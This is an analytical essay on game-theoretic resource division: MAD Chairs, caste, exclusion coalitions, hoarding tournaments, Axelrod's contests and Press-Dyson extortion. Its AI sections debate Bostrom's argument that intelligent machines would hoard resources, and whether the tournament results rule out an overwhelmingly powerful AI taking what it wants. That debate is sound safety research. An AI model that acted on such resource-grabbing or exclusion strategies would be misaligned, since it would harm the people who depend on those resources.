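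Santos-Lang and Homan conclude that machines that kept people in a lower caste would lack intelligence. According to a forum summary that applies their result to society, caste-like arrangements survive only because no sufficiently smart player has yet organised a reform.

### Two slips and a larger gap

The proof has two errors that are easy to repair. One is in step 3, which gives "n < m" as its justification, although the game requires n > m. The step works with the correct inequality. Let k = n − m be the number of surplus players, and suppose L has the i-th smallest debt. If the chairs are numbered from the most popular, L takes chair i − k, or chair 1 if i − k is below 1. The turn-takers with smaller debts than L occupy the first i − 1 chairs, or all the chairs if there are enough of these players. Since k is at least 1, L's chair is always one of theirs.

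The other error is in step 5, where Santos-Lang and Homan use m/n as the highest possible average. If everyone has to sit somewhere, only m − 1 players can win, so the correct figure is (m − 1)/n. The lemma still holds because a group of turn-takers reaches that average.

The assumption in the induction is a more serious problem. Lemma 1 compares L's present results with those in a group where everyone takes turns, but L cannot create such a group alone. In the three-player caste, suppose Player 1 always wins and Player 3 has the smallest debt. The caste rule and the turn-taking rule both send Player 3 to the most popular chair, so nothing changes if Player 3 alone switches strategy.

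If Players 2 and 3 both switch, Player 2 moves to Player 1's chair, where Players 1 and 2 both lose. Player 3 is now alone on the other chair and wins. Players 2 and 3 swap roles each round until they have both caught up with Player 1. If Player 1 had won ten rounds, Players 2 and 3 would each win ten of the next twenty.

Theorem 1 shows that the losers gain if they leave caste together. It does not show that a single caste player gains by leaving, which would be needed to prove that caste is not an equilibrium. Trust is not much of an obstacle, because Player 2 was going to lose anyway and gives up nothing by helping Player 3, and Player 3 gives up nothing by returning the favour. But the two must notice the opportunity and avoid choosing the same chair.

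The theorem also lets players choose between only two strategies. Santos-Lang and Homan acknowledge this and argue informally that if any other strategy beat turn-taking, a player who passed up the gain from switching to it would be doing the others a favour. Since turn-taking already keeps all favours in balance, this favour must be missing from the accounts, and the group should improve them. The argument shows that a group could record such restraint as a favour, but not that players would respect the accounts when they could profit by ignoring them.

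### Why spoiling is free

The losers can bring down a caste because a player who is due to lose gets zero on every chair, and so loses nothing by sitting with a winner and ruining the winner's round. Konrad and Kovenock's passengers are in the same position, since those at a crowded boat would do no better at any other.

A caste in MAD Chairs is vulnerable partly because the losers lose nothing by resisting. By contrast, in Chicken, the ultimatum game and the class system that Axtell and colleagues modelled, resisting lowers the resister's own payoff. If the losers in MAD Chairs received a small reward for staying in their places, the first one to spoil a winner's chair would forfeit that reward. The losers would then need patience and some confidence that the others would help them later.

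The result also requires that players be able to spoil each other's prizes. In MAD Chairs, anyone can sit in any chair, and two players in the same chair always destroy the whole prize. A winner cannot protect a chair by blocking access, arriving first or fighting off an intruder. The result therefore does not cover players so strong that others cannot reach their seats.

### When a coalition gains by shutting others out

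Free spoiling also helps players who want to exclude others. Suppose some members of a turn-taking group want to get rid of one player. A member whose turn it is to lose can sit on the chair reserved for the victim instead of the usual losing chair. The member gives up nothing in that round. The move may delay the member's next win, because it settles less of the member's debt, but the coalition can make up for that later.

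As the victim keeps losing, their skill rating falls until the others take them for someone who cannot learn the rules and stop reserving a chair. The victim's losses then hardly count as favours, because a player with almost no estimated chance of winning is owed almost nothing for losing. This is why Santos-Lang and Homan call the strategy "gaslighting". Members can repeat it with further victims until there are only as many members as chairs.

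At that point there are m members, one for each chair, and k = n − m outsiders. The outsiders cannot win, but each can spoil one chair. If they choose different chairs, m − k members win each round, and if the members share the losses equally, each wins (m − k)/m of the time. This is the formula (2m − n)/m that Santos-Lang and Homan give. If everyone had taken turns instead, each player would have won (m − 1)/n of the time, or (m − 1)/(m + k). Exclusion therefore pays the members when

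(m − k)/m > (m − 1)/(m + k).

Multiplying out gives m² − k² > m² − m, which means k² < m.

This condition follows from Santos-Lang and Homan's formulas, but they write only that exclusion backfires when n is large enough. Under the condition, n is large enough once the number of outsiders exceeds the square root of the number of chairs.

This is because each outsider leaves one fewer person to share with but can spoil a chair. Turn-takers already lose one chair per round because the surplus players have to sit somewhere, so the first outsider does no extra damage, but each further outsider does.

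| Chairs | Players | Outsiders | Each member wins if outsiders spoil | Each player wins if all take turns | Each player wins if turn-takers can sit out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 33% | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| 10 | 13 | 3 | 70% | 69% | 77% |
| 10 | 14 | 4 | 60% | 64% | 71% |

With four chairs and five players, four players who exclude the fifth each raise their win rate by 15 percentage points, while the fifth player's win rate drops from 60% to zero. This contradicts the idea that intelligent, selfish players would always rather take turns, because four such players would prefer to exclude the fifth. The gain is smaller in larger groups. With 100 chairs and 101 players, excluding one person raises everyone else's win rate only from about 98% to 99%.

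The calculation also assumes that the outsiders spread out. If they pick chairs at random, they sometimes choose the same one, and a member's win rate rises to (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. With three chairs and two outsiders, that is 44%, more than the 40% from taking turns. Exclusion can therefore succeed when the outsiders don't coordinate, even in games where it would otherwise fail.

### Sitting out

The last column of the table covers games in which players may resign from a round. When everyone takes turns, all but one of the players due for the losing chair can sit out. The remaining player is then alone in that chair and wins, so all m chairs produce a winner and each player wins m/n of the time.

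Under this rule, members no longer gain from exclusion if the outsiders keep spoiling different chairs. Members then win (m − k)/m of the time, which is always less than the m/(m + k) they would get by taking turns, because m² − k² is less than m². In the five-player example, they would win 75% of the time with exclusion and 80% by taking turns. Taking turns remains better even if the outsiders pick chairs at random.

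Players who resign give up nothing, since they would have lost the round anyway. Konrad and Kovenock make a similar point about passengers who can choose to stay on the ship. If staying is no worse than losing the contest for a seat, there is an equilibrium in which the number of passengers who stay equals the shortage of seats, and everyone else gets a seat.

However, the whole group has to agree to the arrangement. Santos-Lang and Homan warn that anyone who resigns also gives up the chance to punish players who refuse to take turns. The losers in a caste have little reason to step aside. The winners could offer them a lottery for contested chairs, but Santos-Lang and Homan ask what would stop a player from spoiling after losing the draw. In their example, robots outperform all human applicants for a job, and the rejected applicants might punish the employer or a government that allowed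 the hiring.

The opposite holds if outsiders can neither win nor spoil others' wins. Exclusion is then most profitable, because each of the m members sits alone in every round and wins 100% of the time, which beats every form of turn-taking.

### How outsiders can fight back

Santos-Lang and Homan propose two defences against exclusion. The first relies on uncertainty about who can learn. In their workshop text's example, five players share three chairs, and Player 5 really cannot learn and always picks the same chair. The other four take turns on the remaining two chairs, and those due to lose sit with Player 5, so each of the four wins half the time. If Players 1 to 3 also exclude Player 4, Player 4 spoils one of those two chairs in each round, and the three each win only a third of the time.

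The example fits the condition derived above, since two outsiders are too many for three chairs. Santos-Lang and Homan say that turn-takers count chairs in a way designed to make exclusion backfire like this. But with four chairs and one outsider, the payoffs give the coalition no reason to regret its choice.

The other defence is for an outsider to keep spoiling the chair of the member with the lowest skill rating, which gives that member a reason to change sides. In the five-player example, the targeted member would win nothing, compared with 60% under turn-taking. If that member leaves, there are two outsiders and three members. One outsider can take the vacated chair while the other spoils the chair of the next weakest member, who then has the same reason to leave.

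The outsider can target a particular person only by predicting where that person will sit. If members can privately agree on a new seating plan each round, they can spread the damage among themselves, and each then keeps the 75%. Whether the coalition lasts can therefore depend on how well players model each other, and this ability can favour either the outsider or the coalition.

Spoiling can also enforce old debts. Instead of keeping accounts, a group could follow a fixed rota run by some kind of government. Santos-Lang and Homan object that players could cheat a rota by taking advantage of newcomers, by joining and leaving at convenient moments, or by changing the schedule to suit themselves. A player who is owed wins could respond by "haunting" someone else, following that person from chair to chair until the group repays the debt. The player might lose more by haunting than the debt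 is worth, but Santos-Lang and Homan reply that it may still make sense if a government that ignores old debts is likely to incur new ones.

### Players who cannot learn

Some players may be hardwired to pick chairs at random or to pick the same one every time. If the group reserves a chair for such a player, the chair may stand empty, which wastes a win. Players following either strategy therefore adjust for how likely each other player is to learn.

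The caste strategy is easier to play. Players who cannot learn soon fall to the bottom of the ranking, where the caste rule reserves no chair for them. If the same people play every time, each player only has to return to the chair they had in the last round, which Santos-Lang and Homan call "raw territoriality". They suggest that caste might have evolved first because it is so simple.

Turn-takers have to do more, starting with skipping any chair that players have picked far more often than turn-taking would produce, since they conclude that somebody is stuck there. Then, for each player with a smaller debt than their own, they leave a chair free with a probability equal to that player's estimated chance of learning the strategy. Even a player who has done no better than a hardwired one therefore occasionally gets a chance to show that they are not hardwired.

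Turn-takers who are due to lose go to one of the skipped chairs. A player who stubbornly returns to the same seat therefore keeps finding someone else there, and loses. Several stubborn players on different chairs can do better, because only k turn-takers per round have nothing to lose. With five players and four chairs, that is just one:

| Stubborn players, each on a different chair | Average win rate of stubborn players | Win rate of turn-takers |
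|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% |

These figures follow from the rules of the game and do not appear in the paper. One stubborn player loses to the turn-takers, but three stubborn players do better than the other two, even though none of the three can plan, learn or recognise a coalition. Turn-taking therefore beats stubbornness only if most of the group can already take turns.

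Santos-Lang and Homan also consider hardwired players who treat others as outsiders because of religion, race or sex. These players don't calculate whether exclusion benefits them, so they won't stop when it backfires. Santos-Lang and Homan accept that "extensive waste can be unavoidable" if such players are common enough.

### The abilities the argument requires

Patience matters least here of the four meanings of "more intelligent", because both caste and a fixed rotation are stable without it. Memory and computing power matter more, because players must track debts and skill ratings. Santos-Lang and Homan suggest that people may have failed at cooperative games partly because they lacked accurate records of who had contributed more than their share. They give independent credit-rating agencies that audit each other as an example of how a group might keep such records.

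The accounts become more complicated when a group shares several things. If nice plates and nice cups are both scarce, one set of accounts could cover both, and giving up a cup would earn credit towards a plate. But the group would have to agree on an exchange rate. In a caste society, those at the top of the plate ranking would want each plate favour to count as several cup favours, and those at the top of the cup ranking would want the opposite. Separate accounts avoid this dispute but require more computation, so Santos-Lang and Homan suspect that combined accounts will lose their appeal as computing power grows.

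The remaining requirement is persuasion, because a single loser who understands the theorem can do little until another loser joins in. So Santos-Lang and Homan write that mastering a cooperative game takes persuasiveness as well as correctness. They fault one of the language models they interviewed for proposing a norm that it could not justify convincingly. They also predict that people playing MAD Chairs would drift into caste, but would switch to taking turns once the screen displayed the moves that each strategy recommends. If they are right, players need not be intelligent enough to discover turn-taking themselves if somebody shows it to them.

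Santos-Lang and Homan stress that their proofs describe a population of perfectly intelligent players and do not predict what actual players would do. To gather evidence about imperfect players, they proposed public tournaments in which anyone could enter a program with a new way of dividing resources. Santos-Lang later ran tournaments between turn-takers and hoarders.

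## Computer tournaments between turn-takers and hoarders

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so very different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to build ships can both use more energy, materials and computing time. Bostrom saw a danger in this because people depend on those resources too.

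Santos-Lang says that computer tournaments falsify this claim, because hoarders, who try to keep winning instead of giving others a turn, lost to turn-takers. The MAD Chairs proof allowed only caste as an alternative to taking turns, whereas a tournament can include any strategy someone can program.

### The games, the winner and the cost of ignoring advice

Santos-Lang reports the tournaments in *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, a preprint he describes as under review. The games include the lifeboat problem and the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem. The study examines what happens as "advised" players, who follow a computer's recommendations, join a population that is dividing scarce resources.

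The clear winner was a turn-taking strategy that keeps accounts of favours and debts, as in MAD Chairs. Santos-Lang's posts about the study describe the results in words, without scores or a list of the hoarders, so they do not show how wide the margin was or how strong the competition was.

The winner's advantage comes from memory and computing power, which a player can borrow by following advice. Santos-Lang compares this advice to a chess program's and says that people who follow it will get as large a share as anyone else.

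The title refers to four costs of letting people decide for themselves. Without the advice, society misses out on a fairer and more efficient division, and people in lower castes bear most of that loss. As more players adopt the advice, the rest fall behind. Each of them also loses personally by ignoring the recommended moves, and Santos-Lang says this loss grows exponentially with the number of followers. Finally, independent players make coordination harder for everyone, which gives the advised players a financial reason to ban independent choice.

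Under the rules of MAD Chairs, the amount a player loses by taking turns can grow. Suppose that five players share four chairs, and each player who doesn't take turns stubbornly keeps a separate chair. The table compares what one stubborn player wins by staying put with what that player would win by starting to take turns.

| Other players already taking turns | Win rate if the player stays put | Win rate if the player switches | Change from switching |
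|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | −25 points |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| 4 | 0% | 60% | +60 points |

These figures follow from the rules and are not tournament results. They are consistent with Santos-Lang's claim that the pressure to follow the advice increases as others follow it, but the pressure begins only when three of the other four players already take turns. A player who switches to turn-taking earlier gains nothing or loses.

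Turn-takers do not always benefit from converting the last stubborn player. Four turn-takers facing one stubborn player each win 75% of the time, but only 60% once that player joins them. If the rules let players sit out, the four would want the fifth to join, because all five could then win 80% of the time.

Santos-Lang has also run sessions with people. *Journalism about game theory could advance AI safety quickly* explains that the chairs in the human version of MAD Chairs are buttons on a screen. The newer sessions use the tournament software, but their results are unpublished, and he has reported them only in posts. He says that participants failed to take turns, clashed over whether to follow the computer's advice, and differed in how willing they were to give up their own choices. He also mentions a sample of United States residents who hoarded of their own accord, but gives no numbers,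 so these findings are hard to weigh.

### Why tit for tat won

Santos-Lang compares his tournaments to the repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The format became popular enough that *Oyun* (Pence and Buchak, 2012) presented a free program for running such tournaments in the classroom.

Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs, and in the first tournament every program played every other for 200 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 point each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator earned none. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It also won a second tournament with 62 entries, although the new entrants knew how the first had ended.

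Tit for tat never outscores its opponent within a match, because it defects only after the opponent has defected. It won on total points because it settled into long runs of mutual cooperation with cooperative programs, and exploiters could take advantage of it only briefly.

Whether that is enough depends on the other entrants. In the example below, five programs each play the other four for 200 rounds. The last three columns show each type's total points.

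| Entrants | Each tit for tat | Each unconditional cooperator | The constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tit for tat, 1 unconditional cooperator, 1 constant defector | 1,999 | 1,800 | 1,612 |
| 1 tit for tat, 3 unconditional cooperators, 1 constant defector | 1,999 | 1,800 | 3,204 |

Tit for tat earns the same score in both fields but wins only the first. In the second, the defector earns 1,000 points against each of three opponents that never retaliate.

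Axelrod found that his own results also depended on which programs entered. He calculated that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited its tolerance of single defections.

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common over time. Among the programs willing to defect first, the one that had placed highest in the second tournament spread for a while, then died out because the weak programs it exploited had disappeared. This supports the idea that exploitation can defeat itself, but only where victims disappear or learn, since a hoarder with a steady supply of victims can keep exploiting them.

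Later contests have not always favoured forgiving players. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes evolutionary tournaments in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma against standard programs. In one run, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after any round, the two leading strategies were grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, and win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that scored well and changes one that did not, so once it has defected against an opponent that doesn't retaliate, it keeps defecting.

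### What the scoring rewards

A tournament's result also depends on how the organisers score it. *A Resource Allocation Tournament* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a round-robin contest between players with equal budgets, shows that the strategy that collects the most points on average can differ from the one most likely to outscore the others.

Some tournaments use scoring rules that favour equality, so fairness in them comes partly from the scoring. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, participants describe their strategies in ordinary language, and a language model plays them against each other. One player divides a fixed sum and the other has to accept. Each player's score is the logarithm of the share received, so an extra unit raises the score more when the share is small. Suppose two players each get one chance to divide the sum. If both take 90%, each receives the same total as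 if both had split it equally, but scores lower.

The players in this game can also read each other's strategies before dividing the money. Axelrod's entrants could not, but programs can identify one another through their moves.

### The Southampton team

In 2004, researchers held a prisoner's dilemma contest to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book on his tournaments. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 of the 223 programs. These programs opened each match with a prearranged sequence of moves to recognise one another. If a designated leader met a helper, the helper cooperated in every later round while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the helper nothing. Against outsiders, the helpers kept defecting to hold down the outsiders' scores. Southampton programs took the top three places, and many of their helpers finished near the bottom.

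Suppose a smaller contest pits one leader and three helpers against six tit-for-tat programs, with 200 rounds per match. The leader cooperates with outsiders, and the helpers cooperate with one another. Ignoring the opening signals, the leader scores 6,600, each tit-for-tat program 4,197 and each helper 2,424. The leader wins, but the team averages only 3,468. If all ten programs had played tit for tat, each would have scored 5,400.

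A similar team could win at MAD Chairs. Suppose a leader, two helpers and two turn-takers share four chairs. If the turn-takers follow their rule and the helpers can predict their seats, each helper can choose the same chair as a different turn-taker, which stops both turn-takers from winning. The leader can then take an empty chair and win every round. This puts the leader ahead of every turn-taker, but the team gets only one win per round, and its three members would average 1.8 between them if everyone took turns.

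This hoarder would come first in a tournament that ranked individual players, but its owner would do worse in one that added up the wins of each owner's players. The hoarder also needs helpers who accept losing every round. Members of an excluding coalition don't have to make that sacrifice, because they share the gains. A selfish player has no reason to become a helper, so the strategy suits an owner who controls several players and cares more about one of them finishing first than about their combined wins.

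### Who has to produce the winning hoarder?

LessWrong readers objected to the conclusion Santos-Lang drew from his tournaments. One applied the objection about unequal strength to an AI that knew of no stronger agent. Another replied that failing to think of a winning hoarder in a limited game proves little. The worry about very intelligent machines is that they could devise strategies nobody anticipated, including actions the game does not allow for.

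Santos-Lang has published the software and says that if Bostrom thinks some hoarding strategy would beat the winner, Bostrom should describe it so that others can run new tournaments. Until somebody offers and tests at least one example, Santos-Lang sees no reason to take the danger seriously, although he accepts that new evidence could change this conclusion. His challenge fits an earlier proposal by Santos-Lang and Homan for public tournaments with leaderboards, where other AI systems could look up the best strategy found so far.

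The challenge is fair to anyone who claims that a hoarder would win these particular games, because they can write the program. If many capable people tried and failed, that would be some evidence for turn-taking. But MAD Chairs already has a candidate for a winning hoarder, a coalition of four players who exclude a fifth and keep their seating plans secret. A convincing tournament would have to include such coalitions, in both small and large groups.

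Santos-Lang's other work gives further reasons for caution. In the MAD Chairs paper, he and Homan warned that AI tournaments would be "systematically flawed" until the competitors were intelligent enough, and they believed language models at the time were not. In an abstract for the University of East Anglia's *11th Annual Behavioural Game Theory Workshop* (2025), Santos-Lang presented turn-taking as an unexpected strategy that overturned accepted ones, and suggested that strategies nobody has thought of might do the same in other games. By that reasoning, someone might still find a hoarding strategy that overturns turn-taking.

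The objection about strength concerns the rules of MAD Chairs, which let any player reach any chair, so a new tournament entry cannot settle it. Differences in strength may also change what players aim for. *A Resource Allocation Tournament* suggests that, if budgets were unequal, stronger players would plausibly focus on winning the contest and weaker ones on collecting points.

The tournaments also test a narrower claim than Bostrom's. Turn-takers want resources as much as hoarders do, and according to Santos-Lang, they take turns because it gets them more. Their success is therefore compatible with the view that resources help with almost any goal, but it challenges the assumption that hoarding is the best way to get resources when others can retaliate. Bostrom was also concerned with an agent so powerful that it has no serious rivals. The tournaments do not cover that case, because every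 player can ruin the others' rounds.

Santos-Lang says that the tournaments falsify Bostrom's claim, but to establish this he would have to show that turn-taking still benefits an agent that can protect what it takes. This matters in practice because he argues that if harmful goals are useful only to agents of limited intelligence, people should speed up AI development to shorten the dangerous period. In the same post, he allows that a slowdown might be necessary to protect people who cannot give up their autonomy quickly enough. No hoarder has won so far, but that is not strong enough evidence to justify speeding up AI development.

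## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and players who recognise it

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure a larger share than its opponent without help, even when the opponent learns. The hoarders in the previous tournaments relied on helpers, accomplices or victims who never learned.

The prisoner's dilemma can be treated as a division game if payoffs are measured relative to mutual defection. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, two defectors earn 1 point each per round and two cooperators earn 3. Mutual cooperation therefore produces a total gain of 4 points a round, split equally. A player who sometimes defects on a cooperative opponent gets more than half of the gain but also shrinks it, because a round with one defector yields 5 points in total instead of 6.

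The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that one player can dictate how the two divide this gain, whatever the other does (*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, 2012). That player only has to remember the previous round. Press and Dyson call the strategy extortion when it gives its user the larger share.

### How one player can dictate the ratio

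In Press and Dyson's example, an extorter who wants three times the opponent's gain cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the last round, 1/2 if only the extorter did, 7/26 if only the opponent did, and 0 if neither did. The table shows where these numbers come from.

| Last round | Extorter's gain over 1 point | Opponent's gain over 1 point | Extorter's gain minus three times the opponent's | Probability that the extorter cooperates next |
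|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extorter's probability of cooperating next is their own last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game, these adjustments must average zero, because the extorter cannot stop cooperating twice without starting again in between. The fourth column therefore also averages zero, which makes the extorter's average gain three times the opponent's. The opponent's moves affect how often each outcome occurs, but not this ratio. Press and Dyson proved the result by setting the determinant of a matrix to zero, which is why they call the family "zero-determinant" strategies.

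The opponent does best by always cooperating. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, so the opponent averages 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 points a round, and the extorter about 3.73. Their gains over mutual defection are 0.91 and 2.73. If the opponent always defected, it would average only 1 point a round.

Press and Dyson's formulas give the scores for other factors:

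| Extorter's gain as a multiple of the opponent's | Extorter's score | Score of an opponent who always cooperates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| No limit | 4.33 | 1.00 | 5.33 |

Each increase in the extorter's demand gains it less than the one before and weakens the opponent's incentive to cooperate, which disappears in the last row. Tit for tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with an extortion factor of 1, so in a long game it ties with every opponent.

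A related strategy sets the opponent's score at any chosen value between 1 and 3, although no strategy lets players set their own. In an online discussion of the paper, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Press described how two players who both know the mathematics can agree to set each other's score at 3. Breaking the agreement can't raise a player's score, and the other player can lower it in response. The knowledge that lets one player extort can therefore support an equal split when both players have it.

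### Adapting to an extorter or refusing

An opponent who merely adapts keeps any change of strategy that raises their own score, without asking what the extorter is doing or why. Press and Dyson simulated ten such opponents, each adapting in a different way, against an extorter with a factor of 5. All ten ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extorter 3.94 points and the opponent 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that adaptation always leads to full cooperation, but they found no exception in many more trials.

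Another opponent might have a theory of mind, meaning it recognises that the extorter has a strategy and could change it. That opponent can defect on purpose to make the extortion unprofitable. Press and Dyson point out that the game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which the extorter proposes a 3:1 split of the gain and the opponent accepts or refuses.

If the opponent refuses for good, both players get 1 point a round, so the opponent loses 0.91 points a round and the extorter loses 2.73. A greedier extorter is more exposed to this threat. With an extortion factor of 10, the opponent would lose only 0.31 and the extorter would lose 3.13.

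An opponent's threat to refuse works only if the extorter is paying attention and can still change strategy. Press and Dyson imagine an extorter who chooses a strategy and then leaves it running unattended. Refusing is useless against that extorter, and an opponent who understands the scheme perfectly can do no better than one who blindly adapts.

Opponents also have to notice the extortion. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) points out that the definition requires an exact algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating. The opponent has to estimate those probabilities from the moves it sees. Comparing scores over a long stretch may be easier, since the ratio of the gains stays the same whatever the opponent does.

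Longer memory does not raise the opponent's highest possible score. Press and Dyson prove that if one player reacts only to the last round, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same average result as some strategy that also uses only the last round. Longer memory might still help the opponent identify the extorter's strategy sooner.

People have given in to extortion by computers. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against extorting and generous programs. In long games where people knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extorting programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Once people had time to learn, they cooperated about as often with extorting programs as with generous ones. This fits the lunch example, because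 a person who knows that a program won't change its strategy has little reason to punish it.

An extorter may also refuse to give in for reasons outside the game. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, a 2019 paper, punishment fails to discipline extorters if they earn something extra for being more competitive.

### What happens when extorters become common

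When two extorters meet and each demands three times the other's gain, both demands can hold only if both gains are zero. The players therefore end up defecting forever and earn 1 point each.

In the online discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to Press and Dyson's term "evolutionary" for opponents who adapt, because evolution requires a population. In a population, a successful strategy spreads and increasingly meets itself. A strategy that guarantees its users more than their opponents then fails, because two players using it cannot each get more than the other.

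The table gives the average score per round in very long games between four strategies, assuming no mistakes and an extortion factor of 3.

| | Against an extorter | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit for tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter earns | 1 | 3.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconditional cooperator earns | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit for tat earns | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
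| Constant defector earns | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

An extorter among unconditional cooperators earns 3.73 while the cooperators earn 3, so extortion spreads. If these are the only two types, the population settles at 4/9 extorters. Both types then average about 2.5, so the extorters do no better than their victims, like the greedy players in Skyrms's mixture. Constant defectors could invade the population of extorters and cooperators, since they would earn 3.2.

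Extorters cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players. An extorter can force its gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 point to be three times its opponent's, but tit for tat forces the two scores to be equal. Both conditions hold only if each player earns 1 point per round. A lone extorter therefore earns 1, while the tit-for-tat players earn 3 from playing one another.

Extorters can nevertheless help a population escape from constant defection. An unconditional cooperator among defectors earns nothing, but an extorter earns as much as the defectors, so extorters can become more common by chance. Once extorters make up more than about 52% of the population, a cooperator earns more than they do, because it gets 1.91 from each extorter while they get only 1 from each other.

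*The Art of War*, a paper on strategies in populations, summarises a related result by Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze, who showed that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolution but can be effective if players can identify their opponents and play each type differently. An extorter with this ability would overcome the main weakness of extortion, because it could cooperate with other extorters and exploit everyone else, much as the Southampton programs favoured their own leaders.

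### Generous strategies

Some zero-determinant strategies are generous. A generous player measures both scores against the payoff for mutual cooperation (3 points) instead of mutual defection, and accepts a larger shortfall than the opponent. With a factor of 2, the generous player falls short of 3 points by twice as much as the opponent does.

When two such players meet, each accepts a score that falls short of 3 points by twice as much as the other's. This is possible for both only if neither falls short, so each earns 3. A constant defector can exploit a generous player who cooperates with probability 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the first table. The defector earns about 1.89 and the generous player about 0.78. But the defector would earn 3 by cooperating, so a defector who adapts has a reason to stop defecting.

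The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered an extortionate strategy and a generous one in a tournament like Axelrod's. Dyson noted in the online discussion of their results that the extortionate strategy won many matches but had a low total score, while the generous strategy won few matches and scored highly.

How well a strategy does depends on its rivals, as it did in Axelrod's tournaments. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse settings.

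Stewart and Plotkin found in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* that a cooperative strategy in a population resists invaders better if it shares the benefits of cooperation generously and punishes rare defections. Extortionate tendencies have the opposite effect and help a strategy of constant defection keep invaders out.

### Longer memory and larger groups

Press and Dyson's result about memory concerns the scores possible when two players are paired. Stewart and Plotkin found that memory matters more when a whole population evolves. In their model, groups of n players repeatedly decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. Each contribution costs the contributor C and produces a larger benefit B, which the group divides equally. Players decide based on how often they and the others contributed in the last m rounds.

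The folk theorem guarantees that some strategies can sustain cooperation, so Stewart and Plotkin asked how common such strategies are. They took random strategies that produce full cooperation when everyone uses them and calculated the probability that one could resist every less cooperative invader. They did the same for strategies that produce constant defection.

In two-player games, longer memory favoured cooperation because players who remember more rounds can punish someone who defects only occasionally. Longer memory also lets defectors punish someone who cooperates occasionally, but this makes little difference because the defectors would have defected anyway.

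Larger groups favoured defection. A player who stops contributing saves C and loses B/n, that player's share of the benefit. If C is 1 and B is 1.2, the player gains 0.4 by stopping in a pair, but 0.88 in a group of ten. Punishment is also less effective in larger groups. When the whole population plays in one group, every strategy of constant defection can resist invasion.

Stewart and Plotkin then let memory evolve along with the strategies in a population of ten, starting with players who remembered a single round. When they played in pairs, defectors dominated at first, but memory lengthened and cooperators replaced them. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations, and defectors continued to dominate. If longer memory carried a penalty, players in small groups evolved an intermediate amount of memory.

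Longer memory spread because players who had it were better at displacing weaker strategies, although it gave no direct advantage against a strategy that resisted all invaders. In the model by Axtell and colleagues, by contrast, longer memory prolonged quarrels because players used it only to predict an average opponent. Memory seems to help fair division when players can use it to hold particular partners to account and the group is small enough for punishment to hurt.

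### Selfish learning and its rivals

Extorters exploit selfish learners, who adopt any change in strategy that increases their own payoff. Selfish learners also do badly against each other. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues simulated pairs of players who could each give up 1 unit of payoff per round to give the other 2. The players began with random strategies based on the previous round, then repeatedly compared their strategy with a slightly altered version and kept whichever earned them more. About 6% of 100,000 pairs ended up cooperating, and the great majority defected.

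McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. A team learner favours changes that raise the two players' total payoff when their payoffs are close. When the payoffs are far apart, it favours changes that narrow the gap, which is meant to prevent exploitation.

One team learner was enough to make most pairs cooperate, even when the other player learned selfishly. If both start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal but low, so the team learner occasionally tries cooperating. This lowers its own payoff at first. But as the team learner begins to cooperate conditionally, the selfish partner finds that it earns more by cooperating, and both players' payoffs rise.

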